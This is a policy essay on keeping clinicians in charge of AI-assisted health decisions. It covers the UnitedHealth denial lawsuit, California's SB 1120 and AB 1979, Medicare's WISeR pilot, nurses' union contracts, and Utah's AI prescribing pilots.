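InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the news site STAT that managers had set a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined and fired employees who departed from the projections, whether or not their patients needed more care. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as a guide. That would be hard to accept if the reported goal was real and managers enforced it, but no court has decided either point.

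In February 2025 the federal court in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* (Becker's). The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that clinicians would make coverage decisions. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) reports that the court allowed them to seek evidence on whether the company had kept that promise. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records showing whether the tool was designed to override doctors' judgement, according to *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (Law360).

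The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in the autumn. On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The defence relies on the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar damages that would in effect change a price regulators have accepted. The plaintiffs had objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for adding a defence had passed more than a year earlier.

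Even if the plaintiffs win, a contract is a weak way to reserve a decision for clinicians, because an insurer could remove the promise from next year's plan. Lawsuits under state law may not protect the clinicians' role either. In July 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a separate case about how UnitedHealth marketed its Medicare Advantage plans, ruling that federal law overrode the state laws involved (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*).

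### California's SB 1120

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) took effect in January 2025. Insurers had denied about a quarter of all health insurance claims in the state the year before, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). That figure covers denials of every kind, so we can infer little from it about how many involved an algorithm.

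State law already required a competent clinician to make any denial on medical grounds. SB 1120 adds that an AI system, algorithm "or other software tool" may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. The wording is broad enough to cover a matching program like PxDx. A tool may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients, and must consider the individual's medical history and circumstances. The clinician must make the decision by "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's circumstances and, where applicable, the patient's medical history.

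Under this wording, a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds is breaking the law, because she can't have considered 50 people's circumstances. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, so an inspector has to show that the doctor didn't review the cases. State officials can inspect the software and fine a health plan for each failure, and they must check compliance during their periodic surveys of plans. A plan that wilfully violates the law commits a crime.

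Three insurers' associations asked the legislature to remove the clause reserving these decisions for clinicians. They argued that health professionals already monitored the tools, that patients could take disputes to independent medical review, and that stricter rules about who may review a request would add costs. Van Terheyden's case shows that independent review can work, but if only 5% of patients appeal, it doesn't help the rest.

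### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Original Medicare, the government-run insurance programme for older Americans, used to require prior authorisation for very few services. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began a six-year pilot called WISeR. It covers more than a dozen procedures in six states, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and risk not being paid. Private technology companies review the requests, often with AI. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial.

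These companies earn money from denials. Medicare reimburses its usual contractors for the cost of their reviews but pays WISeR's contractors a share of the spending they prevent, according to *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. EFF puts the share at up to 20%.

Suppose a procedure costs $1,000 and the contractor keeps 20% of the savings from a denial. The contractor earns $200 if the denial stands and nothing if the procedure is approved. Five minutes of a clinician's time, at an assumed $150 an hour, costs $12.50. The contractor can easily afford a proper review, so the cost of the clinician's time is a smaller threat to that review than it was at Cigna. The greater worry is that her employer, the contractor, loses $200 if she approves the treatment.

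CMS has tried to counter this incentive. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, contractors lose the payment if an appeal succeeds, pay for reviewing every resubmitted request, and are paid only once per patient for a given service. CMS also audits their decisions and cuts payments for inaccuracy or lateness. But records EFF obtained through its lawsuit show that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, which would still leave at least $180 in the example. Patients and doctors can appeal a denied claim, but a patient who gives up after a refused request never has the treatment, so there is no claim to appeal.

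The same records show that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One contractor, Virtix, denied more than it approved. In Texas, contractors approved about 62% of requests on the first try, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the programme. These denial rates may be high, but CMS chose services it suspected doctors were overusing, so many of the denials could be correct. The rates also don't measure how carefully clinicians reviewed the requests.

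The Texas contractor, Cohere Health, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals and never to deny care. Even if that is true, the clinician's decision may not be independent of the software. If the software approves the easy requests, a clinician knows that it declined to approve every request she sees, and automation bias may incline her to deny them. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics raise a similar worry, particularly where workloads are heavy.

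CMS challenged its contractors early. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that it sent to four of the six between January and March. CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the limit was three. It threatened to withhold payments from the Ohio contractor, which had missed the deadline for its online portal, and questioned Virtix about its pattern of denials. The New Jersey contractor accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Most of these complaints concerned delays and paperwork, which CMS can detect much more easily than a careless review.

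Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country and found that use of the targeted services fell in the first six months, by 15.0% for steroid injections and 19.5% for the other services, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Some doctors may also have stopped requesting the procedures. A rule that a clinician must review every denial would not protect their patients, because there would be no denial to review.

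The pilot's future is uncertain. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but in July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. As of November, a temporary spending law was keeping the pilot running until at least 11 December.

### The case for faster review

Insurers are right that slow review harms patients too. Hanson also describes a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, in which procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved under WISeR. Software that approved the straightforward requests in seconds would spare those patients the wait. CMS wants automatic approval wherever possible, and neither its human-review rule nor, apparently, California's prevents this.

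Insurers can also argue that some denials are good for patients. An unnecessary operation carries risks, and everyone who pays premiums or taxes helps to pay for it. If a rule correctly identifies useless treatments, having a doctor spend five minutes on each claim adds cost without changing the result. This argument is strongest for narrow rules that experts have tested against full patient records. It is weaker for rules that deny a claim because two codes don't match, since van Terheyden's test was necessary even though it failed Cigna's rule.

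Automating approvals would also give doctors more time for the remaining cases, although an insurer could cut their hours instead, as could a hospital that reviews only selected scans. PxDx suggests another risk, that an insurer will begin to deny claims it used to pay once denials take little effort.

### What an inspector could check

California's rule and WISeR's both require a clinician to review a denial, but neither sets a minimum time for the review or specifies what evidence of it she must leave, so neither would reliably prevent review in name only. A minimum of, say, five minutes would be crude, because a doctor could leave the file open that long while she did something else. But an insurer that had to pay for the five minutes anyway would save nothing by rushing her.

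Inspectors could enforce such a minimum by counting the denials each doctor signs, because SB 1120 requires denial letters to doctors to name the professional responsible. At five minutes each, a doctor can review 96 denials in an eight-hour day, or about 4,000 in two months. The Cigna medical director with 121,000 denials would have exceeded that limit about 30 times over.

A regulator could check whether slower reviews were any better by asking independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. CMS could also pay WISeR's contractors for each review regardless of the outcome, much as it reimburses its ordinary contractors for their costs.

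To detect the kind of pressure alleged at UnitedHealth, an inspector would have to ask for employees' targets as well as count signatures. An employee there could have studied a patient's file for half an hour and concluded that the patient needed another week of care, but still have had a target that allowed only a few more hours of care.

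## Nurses, hospital contracts and California's law on clinical judgement

Employees who work under a target know about it long before an inspector does. Nurses are on the ward when new software arrives, and they have their own reasons to complain, since they may lose hours or jobs if it takes over part of their work. The California Nurses Association, a union with more than 100,000 members, has tried to give those complaints a legal basis by sponsoring Assembly Bill 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

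Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that labour leaders wanted Newsom to sign nine AI bills and said his choices would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two, both of which would have protected health care workers.

### How the bill changed

The California Nurses Association's *A.B. 1979* (2026), a fact sheet from March, describes a ban on using AI for health care activities that require a licensed professional's clinical judgement. Taken literally, that could have covered software that helps a radiologist find tumours. The versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show how the legislature narrowed the central duty:

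| Version | What a hospital or clinic had to do |
|---|---|
| March | Not use AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement |
| 9 April | Not use AI to replace that judgement |
| 23 April | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the software's output, and that a professional exercises independent judgement when reviewing and approving decisions based on it |
| Enacted | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgement |

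The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) sets out the objections to the 9 April version of the bill. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, thought it would effectively prohibit tools that summarise records or warn that a patient is getting worse, even when a physician supervised them. A coalition that included the hospital group Kaiser Permanente and Epic, which sells electronic records, called the wording vague. These complaints were fair, because a program that marks a suspicious spot on a scan replaces a little of the radiologist's judgement, and a hospital could not have told how much of this the bill allowed.

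The committee responded with the rule against decisions based "solely" on AI output. According to the Medical Board of California's May *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the new wording was an attempt to meet the opponents' concerns. It let doctors use any software they liked, provided something else also informed the decision. But the wording defined "clinical decision" broadly enough to include educating patients about care after discharge and handing them over to another professional, so nurses would have had to judge AI-drafted discharge leaflets for themselves.

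Hospitals still objected. The California Hospital Association, which represents nearly 400 hospitals and health systems, had asked the committee to remove the limits on clinical AI altogether. In its letter of 24 June, *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), the association complained that the bill "fails to distinguish between AI that informs clinical decisions and AI that replaces them". That criticism applied much more to the early drafts than to the bill as it then stood.

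By 2 July the bill no longer contained the "solely" rule and required professionals only to retain the ability to exercise their judgement. On 30 July the association's lobbyist, Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, told the Senate that it was now neutral "as a result of the July 2 amendments". The Medical Board of California's second *Legislative Analysis* (2026), from August, no longer lists the California Medical Association among the bill's opponents. The hospitals had asked for a weaker bill, but their June letter doesn't single out the "solely" rule, so it is less clear who proposed deleting it.

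### What the law requires

Whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care, health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". The duty does not apply to software companies or to insurers, whose denials come under SB 1120.

The law does not define "reasonable steps". A clinic would presumably fall short of that standard if it gave doctors no way to reject a recommendation or kept the patient's records from them. It is much less clear whether a clinic must also give doctors time to read those records. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the law protects a doctor's causal power and perhaps her epistemic access, but it doesn't require her to use either.

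Two outright bans go further, because taking "reasonable steps" does not excuse a breach. An organisation may not use AI to perform independently any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. Other statutes define these functions, which under California's Medical Practice Act include diagnosing and treating patients. A Californian clinic that worked like the one in Al-Ahsa would have to show that its doctors' sign-off kept the software from diagnosing independently, and that the assistants who followed the software's instructions did nothing that requires a licence.

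The law exempts reminders, as well as documentation and messages that involve no professional judgement. It also excludes patient education from the definition of a decision support system, unless providing it requires a licence. A hospital can therefore probably use software to send standard advice to a discharged patient. The exemption is doubtful if the software interprets her answers and tells her that a fever is nothing to worry about.

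Enforcement is the weakest part of the law. Hospitals and clinics have the duty, but the law names only physicians as violators and puts their violations under the state's two medical boards. A licensing board can also ask a court to stop a violation that amounts to practising without a licence, and regulators keep their other existing powers.

The April version exposed hospitals to greater penalties. It placed the duty in the law on licensing health facilities, under which a wilful or repeated violation is a crime. It also classed every violation as unfair competition, with a civil penalty of up to $2,500. If a five-minute review costs $12.50, as assumed earlier for Medicare's contractors, a clinic that skipped reviews would have lost money if the state imposed the maximum penalty for more than one in 200 skipped reviews. The enacted law omits the unfair competition clause. A prosecutor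 might still treat a violation as an unlawful business practice under California's general law on unfair competition, but the deleted clause would have removed the doubt.

### The doctor with the queue

Suppose the doctor with twelve proposals on her screen approves them all within a minute without opening any records. Under the April wording, her clinic would have had trouble defending this, because each decision rested solely on the software's output and she exercised no judgement of her own. Under the enacted wording, the clinic can argue that she was still able to exercise her judgement, since the records were one click away and nobody stopped her from reading them.

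This reply is less convincing if the clinic made her rush. If it expects 120 approvals an hour, she has 30 seconds for each, and a regulator could argue that nobody can judge a diagnosis and a prescription in that time. If the clinic allows five minutes for each and she takes five seconds so that she can go home, the clinic has probably met its obligation.

The Medical Board could then discipline the doctor under rules that predate AB 1979 and require physicians to meet the standard of care and examine a patient appropriately before prescribing. The California Hospital Association similarly wrote in June that licensing boards already oversee professional judgement. The boards do oversee the doctor, but that does little about an employer who sets her quota.

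A regulator could also argue that software whose proposals take effect unread is diagnosing patients independently, which the law forbids outright. The clinic would answer that a doctor approved every proposal. The law does not define "independently", so a board or a court will have to decide whether nominal review is enough. If it decides that it isn't, AB 1979 will be stronger than its diluted duty alone would make it. The legislature could have used the clearer phrase "reviewing and considering" from SB 1120.

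Many summaries of the law make it sound stricter than it is. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) states that hospitals must take steps to ensure that a provider "exercises" independent judgement, and its heading says the clinician makes the final call. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) likewise reported that a doctor or nurse would have the final say. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) is closer to the text, describing a duty to preserve the provider's *ability* to exercise judgement. The stricter readings may do some good, because a hospital with cautious lawyers may do more than the law requires until someone tests the law in court.

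Even a doctor who reads every file is an imperfect safeguard. Mia Bonta, the bill's author, cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they received advice from a systematically biased model.

### The other California bills

SB 503, which Newsom also signed, deals with bias of this kind. From January 2027, developers and users of clinical decision support systems must make reasonable efforts to identify systems that could give some groups of patients worse care, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Developers must tell hospitals about a system's training data, intended uses and foreseeable risks, and hospitals must monitor its effects. A hospital that monitors these effects well could find patterns of error that individual doctors see too few patients to notice.

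AB 2575, which Newsom vetoed, would have protected clinicians who disagree with the software. Suppose a triage program rates a man with pneumonia as low risk, and a nurse overrides it because he has asthma. She is right, but her manager reprimands her for holding up the queue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a real model, trained on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients, that would have made the program's mistake. Testing showed that it recommended treating asthmatics as outpatients, because they were less likely to die of pneumonia. They were less likely to die because hospitals gave them extra care.

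According to the California Legislature's analysis, AB 2575 covered retaliation based solely on a worker's decision to override the software or rely on it, and a nurse who faced it could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. The companies that built or deployed the software could not have escaped liability for harm to a patient by arguing that a clinician should have overridden it. The April version also entitled staff to written notice about any such system their employer gave them, according to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026).

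LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) records that the Senate first voted 18 to 10 in favour of the bill, short of the 21 votes needed to pass it in the 40-member chamber. The Senate passed it soon afterwards.

Holland & Knight reports that Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Both objections have some force. The manager could say that she reprimanded the nurse for slow work, so the override was not the only reason. If she said instead that the override was bad nursing, the commissioner would have to decide whether it was. A new bill could send that question to the nursing board. Neither objection applies to the liability rule, which would have made it harder for a software company to use the clinician as a scapegoat.

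Newsom did sign another bill, SB 947, which from July 2027 bars employers in California from disciplining or dismissing anyone based on software output alone. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence. A hospital will need more than an algorithm's output to fire a nurse, although the legislature dropped the equivalent rule for treating a patient. SB 947 is probably easier to apply than AB 2575 would have been, because the employer must provide evidence and the worker does not have to prove a motive.

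The other vetoed bill, SB 903, would have limited AI in psychotherapy to administrative and supplementary support. It would have required a licensed professional to approve any diagnosis or treatment plan that AI produced, and barred AI from conducting therapy directly unless the federal Food and Drug Administration had cleared it. Newsom objected that the bill's definitions were so broad that they could harm legitimate clinical tools not intended to replace therapy. He praised the aims of both vetoed bills and urged the legislature to try again.

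### What a contract can add

A union can also bargain for protections that a legislature leaves out. Under most American union contracts, a nurse who thinks the hospital has broken a term can file a grievance, and an independent arbitrator decides the case if the two sides cannot settle it. These contracts usually require the employer to have just cause for discipline. The triage nurse would then not need to prove that the override was the only reason for her reprimand, because her manager would have to justify the reprimand.

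New York nurses won contract terms on AI after their strike in 2026, and a contract at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh followed in the autumn. In July, the New York hospital Montefiore was in a dispute over 12 nursing posts. Posts are relatively easy to argue about because both sides can count them, but it is harder for a union to show that the remaining nurses no longer have time to question the software.

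The value of a contract term on AI therefore depends on what it lets the union check. A promise that AI will "support" nurses gives an arbitrator little basis for a ruling. A limit on approvals per hour is much easier to enforce, particularly if the union can see the software's logs. Advance notice of new systems would also help, since National Nurses United, the California association's national union, complains that employers mostly introduce AI without nurses' knowledge. A clause protecting good-faith overrides would give nurses part of what AB 2575 would have given them.

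Unlike a statute, a contract covers only the hospitals that signed it, and it expires, often within a few years. A union may give up its AI clause to get a pay rise, and the patients whom the clause protected take no part in the negotiations. Small practices seldom have a union. But a contract does not depend on the survival of a state law, which matters while President Trump objects to state-by-state regulation of AI.

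Sparrow and Hatherley doubted that a demoralised medical profession could win political battles over AI. California's organised nurses did get a bill passed and signed, though not in the form they wanted.

### Protecting jobs and protecting patients

Hospitals can object that nurses' unions are defending jobs and calling it patient safety. The unions are fairly open about their interest in jobs. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labour federation, says AB 2575 ensures that AI tools "do not replace our jobs".

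The two aims can conflict. A union strong enough to insist that two radiologists read every mammogram could have prevented the AI-supported screening that saved radiologists so much time in the Swedish MASAI trial. Patients elsewhere in the hospital might then have waited longer for a radiologist. Where nurses are scarce, a rule that keeps them on work that software does safely similarly leaves them less time for other patients.

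But hospitals and many doctors have money at stake too. The California Medical Association opposed a bill whose stated purpose was to protect its members' judgement. It gave good clinical reasons, but the bill also imposed duties on physicians' own offices. Every party to the dispute had an interest in the outcome, so it makes more sense to ask what each is in a position to see.

Workers often see things that managers miss. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser, told Johnson that her hoarse voice had caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. A manager who looks only at the scores might conclude that she is cold. Pillion knows why her score may be wrong, and she has a reason to say so because a low score could count against her.

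People with something to lose are more likely to report a breach, but their reports aren't necessarily correct. A union's interest in protecting jobs also affects which breaches it pursues. If a hospital replaces twelve nurses with software that works well, the union has strong reason to complain, even if no patient is worse off. It has less reason to object if the hospital keeps all twelve and has them approve AI recommendations at 30 seconds each, even though that work protects nobody. Complaints from nurses are therefore a good reason to investigate a hospital, but someone without a stake in the jobs should decide whether there was a breach.

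Some contract terms would help both nurses and patients. If a hospital must allow five minutes for each AI recommendation that a nurse approves, she can handle 12 an hour instead of 120. The patient gets a real review, and the hospital needs more nurses to provide it.

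## Where AI may treat patients without a clinician and where it may not

California's new law and the nurses' contracts protect clinicians who are already involved in the work, but Utah is testing whether some patients need a clinician at all. Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to ask a chatbot to renew their blood-pressure prescriptions. If the first results are good, the state intends to let the chatbot's decisions take effect before a doctor has seen them. Illinois, by contrast, barred AI from conducting therapy in 2025. If companies and investment favour the permissive states, the stricter ones may come under pressure to loosen their rules.

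### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can temporarily set aside a state rule for one company's product if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Its first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot may renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The chatbot can extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

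ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how the chatbot handles a renewal. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about her medical history. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it passes her to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service. A Doctronic founder told Fortune (2026) that the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

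The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases in which the doctor's role shrinks. In the first, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each renewal soon afterwards, and in the third, physicians check only a random sample. Doctronic could originally qualify for the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 in each group of medications and has removed two drugs from the list of eligible drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. One of them, flecainide, treats abnormal heart rhythms but can cause dangerous ones in some people with heart disease.

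The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. In a letter that the state dates to 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked for its immediate suspension. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, summed up the answer they got as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don’t have a say in it". The state declined, pointing out that a physician still approved every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. Physicians did approve every renewal in the first phase, but the board was worried about a later phase, in which the AI authorises renewals independently.

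About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found vulnerabilities, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence that the pilot helped patients, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

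### What agreement with doctors can show

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information about the rest, which a second physician reviewed. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of the resulting referrals overly cautious.

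The 97% figure probably overstates the AI's performance. A second physician looked only at renewals the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the figure but never lower it. Both physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, neither would have known to object. And the reviewers worked for the company whose product they were judging, although the state has begun an independent review.

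If doctors check 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Doctronic's founders thought tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. At 1.2%, 20,000 renewals would include 240 serious errors. Under the original plan, physicians would review the next 1,000 patients' renewals after they were issued, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. If they found no serious errors there either, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%, or 48 errors in 20,000 renewals.

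These are upper limits, and the real rate may be far lower. A fair test would also compare the AI with ordinary practice, where a busy doctor may renew a prescription after a glance at the chart. Utah's officials made this comparison in May when they considered whether to require the AI to check a patient's existing health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the record's advantages against the information American clinicians routinely use for renewals.

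Every prescription in the pilot carries a licensed physician's name, even if no physician sees it before it reaches the pharmacy. In the later phases, that physician will have approved a protocol and, at most, reviewed the individual decision afterward. Utah is therefore holding a human answerable for each decision without requiring a human to approve it. Patients keep their right to sue, and the company must insure itself against harm caused by the AI, so an injured patient should be able to get compensation. But the named physician may be unable to explain why the software classified the renewal as safe, and she could be the first person the patient blames.

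### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah extended its medical AI pilots beyond prescription renewals. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three new pilots, one of which lets Nolla Health's app prescribe creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. The app scores photographs of the patient's face taken from five angles and chooses a treatment from a short list. In the other two pilots, August AI will renew existing prescriptions and Expect Fitness will use AI to plan exercises for pelvic floor problems.

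Two physicians must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions in the first phase. To advance, the app must agree with them at least 95% of the time and catch every "hard stop", such as a pregnant patient it should refer to a doctor. Doctronic's renewals might pass or fail Nolla's 95% threshold depending on whether agreement is measured by the first physician's verdict (91%) or the more lenient figure (97%), so regulators need to define agreement before they see the results.

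The hard-stop requirement is strict, but a small pilot tests it only weakly. If 3% of applicants are pregnant, 400 applications would test the pregnancy rule about a dozen times. Utah says outside auditors will stress-test the pilots' safeguards, and those tests could include many invented patients who should trigger a referral.

Acne is a sensible condition for trying AI prescribing without a clinician. The app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50, while a dermatologist's visit typically costs $150 to $300, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A patient who uses the app instead of seeing a dermatologist loses the chance that the doctor might notice a suspicious mole, though a patient who could not afford the visit would not have had that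 chance anyway.

The medical board's protest also seems to have changed how Utah proceeds. Nolla met the board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Utah still reserves some roles for humans, even as it relaxes human review where AI helps patients get routine treatment. Its SB 319, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a health professional to use independent judgement when an insurer denies prior authorisation (Holland & Knight (2026)).

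That line leaves plenty of room for expansion. Doctronic's founders hope to add low-risk new prescriptions such as antibiotics, and one of them, Adam Oskowitz, imagines AI ordering tests and interpreting results so that each doctor can manage thousands more patients. An error in those tasks could do much more harm than a poor choice of acne cream, so good results in the current pilots would be weak evidence for letting AI take them on.

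### A licence for AI companies

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, would go further than Utah. Its model bill for state legislatures would create a new kind of health care provider, a company licensed to deliver care through AI. At the highest level of autonomy, the AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human supervising each case. Azra Bihorac's critical essay *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes the bill's latest version, from September.

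A company would start with a two-year provisional licence. The state would have 90 days to decide on an application, and if it missed the deadline, the company would receive the licence automatically, based on its own sworn statement. If a small state received thirty applications at once and had staff to assess only ten in time, the other twenty companies could start treating patients without any official having examined their evidence. In Utah, by contrast, Doctronic cannot leave the first phase without the office's approval, so if officials fall behind, physicians continue to approve every renewal.

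To move beyond the provisional licence, the AI must perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Courts use a similar standard for negligence, but a judge or jury applies it to a particular decision. A licensing authority would have to apply it to thousands of decisions and work out how many errors a prudent provider makes, and for which patients. An AI could perform better than that provider on average and still be worse for older patients who take several drugs.

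The bill would also make the licence hard to tighten. Two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor would have to approve any rule that materially restricted what AI providers may do, and no other licensing board could restrict reliance on their services. Companies would have to name a physician as medical director, but she would not automatically be liable for the AI's outputs, which has some merit because it avoids blaming a doctor for cases she never saw. Abulibdeh and colleagues wanted liability to move to the organisations that build and deploy medical AI, and the bill partly does this by requiring companies to carry malpractice insurance. But it also caps some of the damages that companies in its testing programme would have to pay, which gives them less reason to find errors.

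The bill's effect on payment may matter as much as its effect on supervision. According to the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), AI companies cannot be reimbursed without a licence, so they must charge patients directly or sell their software to existing providers, who use it to assist their own decisions. Cicero objects that this excludes patients who cannot pay cash. The restriction also helps keep clinicians involved, because a company currently needs a human provider to bill for the care if it wants to be paid by an insurer.

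Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced versions of the bill in March 2026, and neither passed. Idaho's bill has no recorded votes after its referral to a committee (FastDemocracy, *H 945*, 2026), and Iowa's did not get past committee (BillTrack50, *IA HSB766*, 2026). At a hearing in Iowa, only a Cicero lobbyist spoke in favour, while a lobbyist for independent physicians wanted a trained person to remain as a safety check (Iowa Public Radio, 2026). Opponents of regulation also criticised Idaho's bill. Miller (2026), in *House Bill 945*, gave it a score of −6, partly because it would create an 11-member government board.

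These failures are weak evidence that legislators want to keep clinicians in charge, because the legislators never had to vote on the question. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which supplies model bills to conservative state legislators, has posted a similar text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, so more states will probably consider such a bill.

### Scarce doctors and interested parties

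Supporters of these schemes are right that access to clinicians is a problem. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital system, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). That figure excludes newly trained clinicians, though he added that training has not kept pace. A safety review of the chatbot would not record the risk to a patient who runs out of a heart drug and can't see a doctor for two weeks.

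It is much harder to say how many such patients the pilots would help. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting a prescription. That would be about 37,500 deaths. But Pavelle has a product to sell, and his estimate includes people who can't afford their medicine, who won't be helped by a faster renewal unless it also makes the medicine cheaper.

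Utah could improve access to routine drugs without AI by letting doctors write longer prescriptions or letting pharmacists renew them. Either might be cheaper and easier to supervise. But a longer prescription provides no occasion to ask the patient about new side effects, which Doctronic's system must do at every renewal. It is therefore useful to compare the chatbot with other ways of relieving doctors, as well as with a doctor who has time to spare.

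Each side accuses the other of protecting its own income. Cicero's bill warns regulators against serving "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions", and Bihorac replies that the bill's damages cap and two-thirds rule serve AI companies. Both are partly right, since doctors can lose paid visits if patients renew prescriptions without them, and AI companies gain if regulators must approve applications quickly. Independent results are needed because of these interests, but few are public so far. Before the pilot, Doctronic published a study of urgent-care cases in which its AI chose the same treatment plan as the clinician 99% of the time but reached the same diagnosis in only four out of five cases. The results impressed Utah's officials, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), but the study did not test renewing drugs for chronic illness.

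### Abu Dhabi and the American Medical Association

Abu Dhabi has chosen a slower route. In October 2026, its Department of Health published an AI Clinician Framework on how AI might eventually perform activities that normally require a licensed clinician. WAM's *The Department of Health* (2026) states that the department will assess each system on the activities it would perform and require stronger evidence for systems with a wider scope. Physician oversight and accountability apply at every level.

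The department calls the framework a world first, but it has yet to define which activities it will authorise or what evidence it will require. Those standards will determine whether physicians keep a substantial role. Oversight could mean approving each treatment or checking a sample, as in Utah's final phase. An earlier policy from the Department of Health – Abu Dhabi accepted both humans "in the loop" and humans "on the loop", who supervise the system without necessarily approving each output.

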